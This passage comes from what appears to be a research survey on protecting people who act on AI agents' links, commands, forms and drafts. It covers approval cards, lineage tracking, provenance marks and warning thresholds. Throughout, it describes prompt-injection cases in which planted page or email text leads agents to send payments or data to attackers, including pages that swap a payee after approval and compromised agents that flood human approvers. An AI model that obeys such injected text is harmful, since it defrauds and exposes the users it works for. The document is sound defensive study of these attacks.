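Before the click takes effect, trusted code reads the form itself and builds a descriptor, a short record of the pending action. The descriptor lists where the form will send its data and what the recipient, amount and file fields contain, including hidden ones. For the "Save draft" button, it shows a transfer of 5,000 to the attacker's address.

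The browser shows this descriptor on a card in its own interface, outside the web page, so the page cannot restyle the card, add text to it or push part of it out of view. Refusal is the default, and "Deny" is the most prominent button.

A risk gate determines which clicks need a card and how strong the warning should be. Its assessment is based on structure, such as whether a click submits a form, so a harmless label makes no difference. It marks the risk as elevated if the form contains an outside recipient or an amount the user never mentioned, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. Other submissions get a lighter prompt that takes one tap.

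When the browser sends the form, it compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the ones the user approved. This second comparison catches a page that changes after approval. In one test, the page showed the payee the user had named, then substituted the attacker's account as the form was submitted. An ordinary dialog let the payment through, but the comparison stopped it.

#### What the test showed

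The researchers built 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks) and ran them on five models, though three of the models ran only a subset. They also tested GPT-4.1 separately. Across the five models, 78 per cent of attacks succeeded without any confirmation, 72 per cent with an ordinary dialog and none with the card. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card, only slightly fewer than the 80 per cent they completed without any confirmation.

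The paper's abstract and results report attack success rates without defences of 68 to 100 per cent across models, but its list of contributions gives 80 to 100 per cent. The detailed results support the wider range, since the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 68 per cent. The 100 per cent figure comes from a model with only seven trials.

A rule stood in for the person confirming the actions. It refused every card marked as elevated risk and approved all the others. The zero therefore means that the gate flagged, or the final comparison stopped, every attack that got that far. It does not measure how many people would read the card and refuse. Because the gate follows fixed rules, more trials on the same pages would add little, and pages that its designers did not anticipate would be a harder test.

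The gate also didn't block any legitimate tasks, but those tasks were unlikely to trigger it. They involved either no outside recipient or one the user had named, and any payment was for an amount the user had given. Someone who tells an agent to pay this month's electricity bill usually doesn't state the amount, so the published rules would mark an ordinary payment as elevated risk.

The gate also requires the instruction to contain a recipient's address or its domain, so an attacker can't get through by putting a familiar first name in an address. An instruction to "email Sarah" could therefore trigger the warning even if the address is hers. People who see such warnings on routine errands will probably learn to dismiss them.

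### Binding the approval to the whole action

The card's second comparison covers a few important fields, mainly the recipient and the amount, so a page that changed the text of a message after approval could get past it. Showing only a few fields also makes attacks easier to miss. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details let through 20 per cent of attacks when the screen showed just the payee and amount, and 6 per cent when it showed the full action.

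For coding agents, Weng's prototype ties approval to the full text of the command. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the command changes, and blocks any command whose hash differs from the approved one. In a small test, it blocked all three substituted commands. But this protection depends on every command passing through the prototype and on the agent being unable to tamper with the approval screen, and the prototype enforces neither condition.

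Weng also ran the prototype on two public collections of commands, without human participants. The first contains 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary tools, and 10.0 per cent of them passed without a prompt. The prototype flagged the other 1,197 but identified a specific danger in only 405. It marked the remaining 792 as uninspectable, a warning that gives a person no basis for judging the command.

The second collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype prompted for 95.9 per cent of them and marked 87.0 per cent as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on its list of trusted tools. Some of the prompts were justified, since normal commands can delete files. Trusting more tools would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through, because every command in the first collection that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool. A real agent would probably trigger fewer prompts,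 since the second collection covers more than 6,500 tools, many of which an agent would rarely use.

*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a gateway on a separate machine that stores the agent's requested action and shows the user a card on their phone. When the user approves, the phone signs a hash covering every value the agent passed to the tool. The gateway then runs its stored copy, so nothing the agent sends later can replace it.

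The researchers proved that this binding holds, assuming that the user decides from the verified part of the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register the first approval key, and that the page displaying the card shows it accurately. The first assumption is about human behaviour, so only a study with people could test it.

Showing the same card on the phone instead of the agent's own machine made no measurable difference. But none of the experiments compromised that machine's display, and a separate device should help most when the display is compromised.

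| | *The Verifiable Action Card* | Weng | *Approve What, Exactly?* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the approval binds | Mainly the recipient and amount in a web form | The exact command | Every argument of the action |
| What the design assumes | The browser's own code and interface are sound | Every command passes through the software, and the agent cannot touch the approval screen | The gateway and phone are sound, and the user ignores the agent's explanation |
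| Prompts during harmless work | 0.94 per task | 95.9% of ordinary commands | 0.75 per task |
| Who approved in the tests | A rule | Nobody | Rules and language models |

The prompt rates in the table are not directly comparable, because one task can involve many commands. With the third design, the language models refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the full card, usually because the test messages contained placeholder text. Excluding those cases, the rate was about 2 per cent.

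Many tools for building agents don't fully tie an approval to the action that runs afterward. *Approve What, Exactly?* could measure this in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after it was approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some systems, including ChatGPT Actions, attach the approval to the tool rather than the literal command. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a confirmation is valid only once, only for the exact action, arguments and details the user saw, and only if the resource hasn't changed since then.

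### What real people approve when the display is accurate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate displays on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
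| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding the exact arguments helped much less than the experiments with simulated approvers suggested. One reason is that two-thirds of the unsafe requests looked acceptable on their own. For example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from data that the user had told it not to share. To see the problem, a person needs the file's lineage, meaning the sources and steps that produced it.

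The other third violated the instructions in the request itself. Participants still approved 10 of 40 of these when shown the full log and 7 of 40 when shown the stated consequence. Even with a complete and accurate display, roughly one person in five may approve something it shows to be forbidden.

The stated consequence was a short text above the buttons, with links to the events that supported it. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with the stated consequence than with the log, but this may be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. In real use, unsafe requests would be rare, and people would probably pay less attention.

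### What still works outside the agent's program

Once a link is in someone's browser or a command is in their terminal, the agent's software can't make a final comparison; only the terminal or the bank could. But the agent's interface still determines what the person sees before leaving it and what they take with them.

The most useful thing to show a person about a link is its real destination. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires a program to show the target domain and get the user's consent before it opens a link that a server has requested. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, has the same rule. According to a summary by Vercel, a web hosting company, the MCP specification also requires programs to show the full address and forbids them to fetch the page in advance. Programs should also highlight the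 domain and warn about ambiguous addresses, such as those with characters that resemble ordinary letters.

These rules cover links that a server sends in a formal request. Designers could also apply them to links in an agent's ordinary answers, which would reveal when a friendly label hides an attacker's address. This would not have helped with the malicious chats on claude.ai or the doctored bank links in HashJack, because both used genuine domains. A program that isn't allowed to fetch the page also cannot find out where a shortened link finally leads, and phone numbers have no destination to display.

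Commands should appear as complete, readable plain text. The card in *Approve What, Exactly?* shows invisible characters, replaces long runs of blank characters with a count, and marks any value it has shortened. It also warns when a command has a second program written inside it. These features would work equally well in a chat window. Weng's prototype decodes disguised commands and shows what they do, such as running code from the internet. An agent seldom has a good reason to give a person an encoded command, so its interface could display one only with the decoded version beside it.

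A copy button is the last point at which the agent's interface can ensure that the text a person uses is the text they saw. The button should copy the text shown on screen, after the interface has removed or revealed any invisible characters, and never a separate value supplied by the model or a web page. It should also be disabled while any part of a command is collapsed. The clipboard then holds exactly what the person could read, although another program can still change it before they paste.

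A plain statement of a command's effects helps people who cannot read the command, but it needs a source other than the agent's own account. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reports the observed effects to a language model, which allows or blocks the command. An agent could also run a command in a sandbox before handing it over, then show the person which files changed.

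The report describes only what happened in the sandbox. A person's own computer has different files and passwords, and a command may set up something that runs only the next time the computer starts. *Shall We Approve?* tells its approving model not to treat the lack of an observed effect as proof that a command is safe, and a person reading such a report needs the same caution.

Previews of this kind are popular in principle. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends showing which files an action will touch and what it will change. It hypothesizes that previews improve decisions, not only confidence.

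A draft is easier to display faithfully than a command, because the person can read it before sending. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students who used a general-purpose agent were unhappy with one task because the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. An email preview should list every recipient, including blind copies, and name every attachment. A form preview should include values that the page does not display. A spreadsheet preview could list the formulas, which the person will not see on opening the file.

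### Where the guarantee ends

Even an approval perfectly bound to a command can fail when circumstances change, a problem that *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. Suppose a person approves an email to a mailing list and someone adds an outsider to the list before the agent sends it. The same command now sends the email to the outsider too. The paper proposes a trial run to determine the effect, which the person then approves. Copied commands have a simpler form of this weakness, since the effect of a command to delete everything in the current folder depends on which folder the person has open.

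An attacker can also ask repeatedly. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a compromised agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against the full design, even though the design limited the number of requests. The exact rate depends on how often people are assumed to make mistakes, but an approver who sees enough requests may eventually misread one, even if every card is accurate.

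Weng explicitly guarantees only that the display is accurate, not that the person understands it. Even a person who understands it may not know enough to judge it. Researchers made Copilot give a user an attacker's bank details. If the user copies the account number into a payment form, every later screen can show the account and the amount accurately, and the bank can confirm that neither changed after approval. The payment still goes to the attacker, because nothing on those screens shows that the number came from a stranger's email.

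## Marking where each part of an output came from

Knowing that the account number came from a stranger's email would have given the user a reason to stop before paying. Provenance can mean a record of which source supplied each part of an output. It can also mean a label stating that AI made the output, or a signature showing who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

### Three kinds of provenance in one payment draft

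Suppose an agent drafts a payment of €8,400 to a supplier. It takes the supplier's name from a signed contract, the amount from an invoice in the accounting system, and the account number from an email that a fraudster sent this morning.

| Mark on the draft | What the finance clerk learns | What the clerk still does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI label | An AI system wrote the draft | Whether any field is right |
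| Signature | The company's own agent issued the draft, and nobody has changed it since | Where the agent got the account number |
| Record of sources | The name came from the contract, the amount from the invoice and the account number from this morning's email | Whether the email is genuine |

The signature would reveal if a criminal had intercepted the draft and changed the account number after the agent signed it. It doesn't help here, because the agent signs the draft whether the account number is the fraudster's or the right one.

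The record of sources doesn't prove fraud either, since suppliers do sometimes change banks. But the clerk now knows which field to check, and can phone the supplier on the number in the contract. On a form with forty fields, such a record lets a person start with the few values that came from outside the company.

To be useful, the record has to show the source of each individual value, such as an account number. Copilot listed the company's genuine files under an answer that contained the attacker's account number, which made the answer look better supported than it was. The record also has to come from software that logged what the agent read, because a misled agent can name the wrong source.

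### How lineage tracking works

Unlike a value copied from one email, a report or spreadsheet may draw on several files that the agent itself made from earlier ones, so software has to follow the whole chain of sources, or lineage.

Tracking starts when the agent reads an email, file or tool result and software outside the model labels it. An integrity label records how far the data can be trusted, which usually depends on who could have written it. This is the label that matters for the payment draft. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, which matters when a customer list leaks.

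When the agent makes a new file, the file inherits at least the labels of all its inputs. Hossain and colleagues, whose experiment on approval screens compared four displays, write this rule as L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ), where z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are the inputs, and L is the set of sources in an item's ancestry. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps the labels even of inputs that may have contributed nothing to the file, so that the tracker never loses a sensitive source.

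Before the agent acts, a monitor compares the file's lineage with the user's instructions and returns one of three verdicts: "allowed" if it finds no conflict, "violation" if it finds one, and "unknown" if the record has a gap, perhaps because a tool did not report which files it had read. If the monitor treated gaps as safe, an attacker could evade it by routing data through an unrecorded step. If it treated every gap as a violation, it would report violations to people without evidence.

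In the researchers' main example, an agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to send the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in the file two steps earlier.

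The tracker has to record what each step did to the data, such as adding up the rows or copying them, as well as where the data came from. A file of correct totals also comes from the raw rows, so a monitor that checked only the source would block the file the user wanted.

### What CaMeL and FIDES label, and what they cost

Information-flow control, the computer security method behind these labels, dates from the 1970s. Two designs from 2025 adapted it to agents and use the labels to decide what the agents' tools may do.

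CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates the plan from the data. One model turns the user's request into a small program before reading anything untrusted. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts such as an account number from emails and documents. Text planted there can still change a value, but it can't add a step to the program. As the program runs, the software records each value's sources and who may receive it, and checks that record before each tool call.

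FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each value an integrity label and a confidentiality label. It can hide an untrusted tool result inside a variable, so the planning model handles only the variable's name. If the model needs to read the content, FIDES reveals it and treats the model's later decisions as influenced by that content.

These protections make agents somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. Someone also has to write policies specifying which labels are acceptable for each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that cautious restrictions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work, such as following instructions in outside documentation.

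The same paper describes "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label. A language model reads its material as one stream, and software can't easily tell which part produced a given word. If an agent reads twenty emails and a contract and then types an account number, a cautious tracker has to give the number all 21 labels, which wouldn't help the clerk. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much each source contributed, and looser restrictions for material with a verified signature.

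Designers can avoid much of this for values that need no rewriting. If ordinary code copies the account number from a known field of a known document, the number keeps a single label. In the payment draft, the model could choose the document and write the covering note without generating the account number.

The larger limitation is that when an agent gives a person something to act on, there may be no tool call to block. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not prevent planted text from making a summary misleading. If the agent only displays an account number for the clerk to copy, the label recording where the number came from protects the clerk only if the interface shows that label.

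#### Successors in 2026

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes two newer designs. NeuroTaint follows labels through the language model and the ordinary software around it. Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive values in a tool call, such as the account number in a payment. *PACE* (2026) also uses provenance, to decide which capabilities a tool-using agent may use.

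*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software meant to prevent leaks of private records. The software registers each sensitive record in advance, along with its owner and permitted recipients. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both, even if it rewords their contents. A checking model also compares the outgoing text with all the records involved to find paraphrases and coded references. It returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could itself reveal private information. This is suitable for automatic blocking, but a person deciding whether to trust a draft would need to see the reason.

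A label showing where a value came from can also miss what led the agent to choose that value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers the direct flow of data but not its influence on what a program does next. If an agent uses a secret to decide which of two harmless messages to send, the choice reveals the secret even though neither message contains it. Payment drafts could have a similar problem. If a stranger's email persuades the agent to pay supplier B instead of supplier A, the account number may still come from the company's own records and be labelled as trusted. A record of sources should therefore include what influenced the choice of payee, as well as where the account number came from.

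### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a display that shows lineage to the person who approves an action. It quotes the user's original instruction word for word at the top. Below that, it shows the file's history beside the exact action the agent proposes. A statement of the consequence, placed above the buttons, connects the history to the action. For report.csv, the person reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and now proposes to send it to the approved auditor.

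The display never labels the action a violation, even when the monitor has classified it as one, so the person has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in all. The ledger was the display with the stated consequence. The researchers also measured how well the volunteers understood each situation and how demanding they found the work.

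| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension | Workload score (higher is more demanding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Original instruction and chronological log added | 32.5% | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 81.7% | 43.0 |

Giving people the facts in a plain log brought the rate of unsafe approvals down to 32.5 per cent, which was almost three-quarters of the total fall. The ledger's further improvement over the log could be due to chance, as could its gain in comprehension. A team that can't build a ledger could therefore get much of the benefit from a readable log.

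When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The numbers are small, but lineage matters most in these cases. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a history, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

But the ledger added about 17 seconds to the median decision time compared with the ordinary prompt, and volunteers using it refused seven more of the 120 harmless requests.

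The extra reading and refusals would matter more in normal use, where attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the study's rates still hold. For about every 3,250 requests, replacing the ordinary prompt with the ledger would then prevent one unsafe approval, but add about 15 hours of reading and 190 refusals of harmless requests. That could be worthwhile for large payments, but hardly for every file an agent saves.

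#### How often the monitor was right

The volunteers saw only correct statements about each file's history. In real use, the monitor has to work out that history, so the researchers tested the monitor separately, without people. They gave it 120 situations that broke the user's instructions and 120 matching harmless ones. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless situations and returned "unknown" for two.

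Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor found 69 with its full record and 48 without lineage, the links between files. When it did not compare actions with the user's own instruction, it found only 30 and its false alarms tripled, so generic warnings about sensitive actions would be a poor substitute for that comparison.

The researchers then let the monitor automatically block actions by agents based on two small open models. Across both agents, attacks that took effect fell from 110 of 240 to 13. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. The median check took 24 milliseconds.

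The monitor did worse in harder conditions. When attackers adapted to it, it found 60 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When part of the record was missing, it found 51. Blocking every "unknown" in that condition reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. The result with missing records may be the most realistic, because companies whose agents use many outside services will often have incomplete records.

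In practice, most alerts would also be false alarms. In the test, 107 of 112 alerts were correct, because half of the situations were violations. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 48 would be correct.

### C2PA, watermarks and Article 50

Much of the public effort on provenance aims to show whether AI made a picture, recording or text, rather than where each part of it came from. The main technical standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can include an AI label and show which program or camera produced the file, what edits followed and which other files went into it. If someone alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. C2PA can trace links between whole files, but it does not ordinarily connect each number in a document to its source.

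A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In an image, it can consist of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, the model slightly favours certain words where several would do, and a detector looks for the resulting statistical pattern. According to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, the company marks images with both C2PA, an attached record with details of the image's origin, and SynthID, a watermark that preserves a signal when the record does not survive. The company is extending this work to audio and text.

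Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* (2026) traces this extension to the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

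Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The code generally requires marking content with both signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, and by 2 February 2027 their tools must work with one another's.

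The code encourages companies to record more than this, such as the name of the AI system, its provider and the time of creation. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, interprets that passage as referring to C2PA and a related standard. Even if a company recorded all these details, they would not show the finance clerk where the account number came from.

#### What survives copying

Metadata is attached to the file, so when someone copies a sentence from a document into an email, only the characters move and the signed record stays behind. The code therefore allows a watermark alone for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

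A text watermark can survive copying, but it needs enough words for its pattern to be detectable. The code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Most links, phone numbers, commands and form entries are far shorter. An account number of any length could not carry this kind of watermark, because the model cannot choose different digits.

The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, also exempt source code, translations, and short outputs such as captions, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. They exempt outputs that stay within an organisation under suitable safeguards too. The law firm says public and consumer-facing AI is not eligible for "these carve-outs", but it is unclear whether that means all of the exemptions or only the last. Either way, a command or package name is likely to reach the person without a mark.

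Even if a longer draft has a watermark, its recipient may not be able to check for it. Detection is less reliable for text than for images, so the code allows companies to limit text detection to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, which would not normally include a finance clerk.

A record of sources has the same problem. When the clerk copies the account number into the bank's form, the record of where the number came from stays in the agent's interface. The clerk therefore needs to see the source before copying the number, unless the bank's software can receive the record with it.

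#### Why "made by AI" is no evidence of safety

An agent's correct and harmful drafts would both carry an accurate AI label, so the label does not help the clerk tell them apart. The disclaimer on the bot's reply at Meta had the same weakness, because it would have appeared under good advice too.

A valid mark could help an attacker. The shared chats that led Mac users to install malware were real chatbot conversations on real company sites. A signature from the AI company would have passed verification and might have made the instructions seem official. A missing mark doesn't show that content is safe either, because a criminal can write a false invoice by hand.

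AI marks help when the danger is that people will mistake generated content for something else. Some agents that Guo and colleagues tested could not download a document, so they invented one and saved it under the name the user had requested. A mark on that file could show the user that a model had generated it, if the agent's software marked files as it saved them.

Two other parts of the European rules are more relevant to someone acting on an agent's output. An autonomous agent must disclose whom it is acting for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. Organisations must label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) explains that the review must include fact-checking by someone with relevant expertise. A cursory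 approval does not count, and the exemption lapses if AI changes the text after the review. These standards are sensible for any important draft, but the law does not apply them to a private payment instruction.

### Clutter and false reassurance

Source labels give people more to read, and people may take them as a sign that someone has checked the content. Some evidence supports both concerns.

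In the ledger study, the two displays that included the file's history were much more demanding than the ordinary prompt. Volunteers also made better decisions with them, so they evidently used at least some of the extra information. The ledger was no more demanding than the log, even though it added a statement of the consequence. A payment draft needs far less information than either. It could show sources only for the payee, the account number and the amount, and keep the rest one click away.

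Marking sources may falsely reassure people. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI system's wrong one. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also increased their false confidence.

Volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with any other display. Their Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.210 with the ordinary prompt. But every statement they saw was true, so the researchers have not yet tested whether people would notice a wrong one. They warn that a confident but mistaken summary could create the automation bias it is meant to prevent.

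The wording of a label probably matters. When the EU tested its icons for AI content, versions with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than the icon alone. A tick or the word "sourced" beside the account number would suggest that it had passed a check. A plain statement of origin gives the clerk something to act on, such as "From an email received today; differs from the account in the signed contract". The clerk should be able to open the original email or contract from the label. If the software can't trace the number, the label should read "Source unknown".

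## Deciding when to warn, and writing the warning

A label such as "Source unknown" describes an output and leaves the clerk to decide whether to worry, while a flag warns that acting on that output could do harm. Every flag takes time to read, and a mistaken one makes people less willing to read the next. Designers therefore have to choose which outputs to flag and which need a different response.

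### Four possible responses

An agent that has produced a link, command, form or draft can refuse to provide it, provide it with a warning, provide a safer version, or provide it as is. These options are listed from most to least interference with the person's work.

Refusal is appropriate when an output is almost certainly harmful, such as a command to install a package that the registry has removed as malware. But the person still has a task to finish. The Mac owner whose computer Huntress investigated found the malicious instructions by searching for a way to clear disk space, and someone whose agent refuses to help might run the same search. An agent that refuses should therefore explain why and offer a safe way to continue.

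An agent can also refuse only part of a task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who pastes an article and asks for an email summarising it. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The recommended response is to draft the email, forward nothing and ask whether the user wanted the search.

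A safer form lets the person get on with the task while putting less at risk. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help clearing out a mailbox, and the assistant offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generally preferring drafts, recycle bins and dry runs, which show what a command would do without doing it. For a login page, the safer form is a link to the official site. That link should come from a maintained list or the user's bookmarks, because models sometimes invent login addresses. Designers should look for a safer form before they write a warning, since it also protects people who don't read warnings.

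Some outputs, such as phone numbers, have no safer form that a person can try first. Previews can also mislead. *Shall We Approve?* points out that a preview based only on a command's text can miss what the command does, because scripts in a project may do more than their names suggest. The paper's system can restore a snapshot of the workspace, so a command's effects become permanent only after approval. An agent that hands a command to a person could offer similar protection by making a backup first.

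### Sorting outputs by what could go wrong

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention on changes that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. For a link, command, form or draft that an agent hands to a person, a designer can ask whether the person could undo the effect, how far it would spread, whether third parties would bear the loss, and whether any value came from an unverified source. The first three answers affect how large the harm would be, and an unverified source makes harm more likely.

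| Output | Can the person undo it? | Who is affected? | Unverified value? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command that lists large files | Nothing to undo | The user | No | Hand over plainly |
| Draft reply to one colleague | A correction is easy | The user and the colleague | No | Hand over plainly |
| Command that deletes a shared folder | Only from a backup | The whole team | No | Safer form: move the folder to a recycle bin |
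| Bank login link found on a web page | Not reliably, once a thief has the password | The user | Yes | Safer form: link from the user's bookmarks |
| Payment to an account number from an email | Rarely | The company and its unpaid supplier | Yes | Flag |
| Install command for known malware | Rarely | The user and possibly colleagues | Yes | Refuse |

A user can accept a risk to their own files but not to a customer's, so risks to third parties deserve particular care. The software should count losses to other people when deciding whether to warn.

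### A threshold for showing a flag

A simple rule can settle the cases in between. Show a flag when

p × L × a > c

Here p is the probability that acting on the output does harm, L is the loss if it does, a is the share of those harms that a flag would avert, and c is the loss from interrupting the person. The expected loss is pL without a flag and pL(1 − a) + c with one, so the flag is worthwhile if paL > c.

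In *Are You Sure?*, the share of attacks that people missed was about 18 per cent lower with an interrupting alert than with a static notice, which gives a rough value for *a*. If the interruption takes half a minute of a clerk's time, worth €0.50, flagging the draft payment of €8,400 is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 3,000. For a €20 order with the same flag, the chance of harm would have to be above about 1 in 7.

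The probability should be for the particular output and reflect everything the software has checked, including where each value came from. Under the rule, even a large loss doesn't justify a warning so vague that it averts nothing, because a is then zero and the warning only interrupts the user.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Most flags would be false alarms, as would most of the lineage monitor's alerts, because real problems are rare in both cases. Suppose that 1 output in 2,000 is harmful, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 200,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 3,998 of the 199,900 harmless outputs, so about 1 in 43 of its 4,093 flags is correct.

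Someone who receives 20 outputs each working day would see about two flags a week, but a correct flag only about every five months. By then they would typically have dismissed dozens of false alarms and have good reason to expect another.

Catching more of the harmful outputs would barely make the flags more reliable. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 1 flag in 41 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 per cent would make nearly one flag in three correct.

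If the detector can't be improved that much, the designer can apply it to fewer outputs. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 outputs could cause a serious loss and contain a value from an unverified source, and 80 of the 100 harmful outputs are among them. Running the same detector on only these 4,000 produces 76 correct flags and about 78 false ones, so about half of the flags are correct. The person who receives 20 outputs a day would see a flag about once every three months.

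This approach misses 24 harmful outputs instead of 5, but it can still prevent more harm, because a flag only works if people heed it. It gives 76 correct flags, and half of its flags are correct. The alternative gives 95 correct flags among thousands of false ones. The smaller set prevents more harm if the extra false alarms make people more than a fifth less likely to act on a correct flag.

If a designer applies the threshold rule to one flag at a time, it leaves out how each false alarm makes later flags less effective. A flag on the €8,400 payment with a 1 in 43 chance of being right passes the threshold rule because it saves about €35 on average and the interruption costs €0.50. But the €0.50 covers only the clerk's time. A designer can add an estimate of the lost effectiveness to c or, more practically, limit how many flags a person sees in a week and reserve them for the largest expected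 losses.

### Habituation and how people treat warnings

In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell showed consent dialogs to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept a dialog the more it resembled a software licence agreement, which most of them had clicked through many times before. This suggests that habituation to one message carries over to others that look like it. People could therefore ignore even a rare and accurate warning if it resembles a cookie banner or a routine permission prompt, so it should look different from both.

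Warnings can nevertheless work. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that people continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But people continued past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. False alarms may be part of the reason, because certificate warnings often appear on harmless but badly configured sites. They can't easily explain all of it, since people continued past only a third of Firefox's certificate warnings. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this study that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

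*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people also review agents' work less well when approval requests become too frequent or come under time pressure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described almost abandoning review when a delivery was due. Other interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely would turn them from a user who benefits from AI into a maintainer of it. A flag therefore has to work for busy people who haven't read the rest of the agent's output.

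### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under the Model Spec, an assistant should keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones, and favour steps that are easy to undo. Before an irreversible step, it can reduce the risk by backing up data or doing a dry run. If the source of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should lean towards asking the user before doing anything with serious consequences. OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation of trivial actions, which could train users to confirm everything automatically.

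These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" but no change to the rules on side effects.

In OpenAI's Model Spec, the examples of side effects are actions the assistant takes itself, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They don't include a deletion command that the user will run, although it would delete the same files. The Model Spec's guidance on execution errors is more relevant to commands, drafts and other output that users act on themselves. It gives a wrong medication dose as an example and asks the assistant to express uncertainty and give users what they need to make an informed decision.

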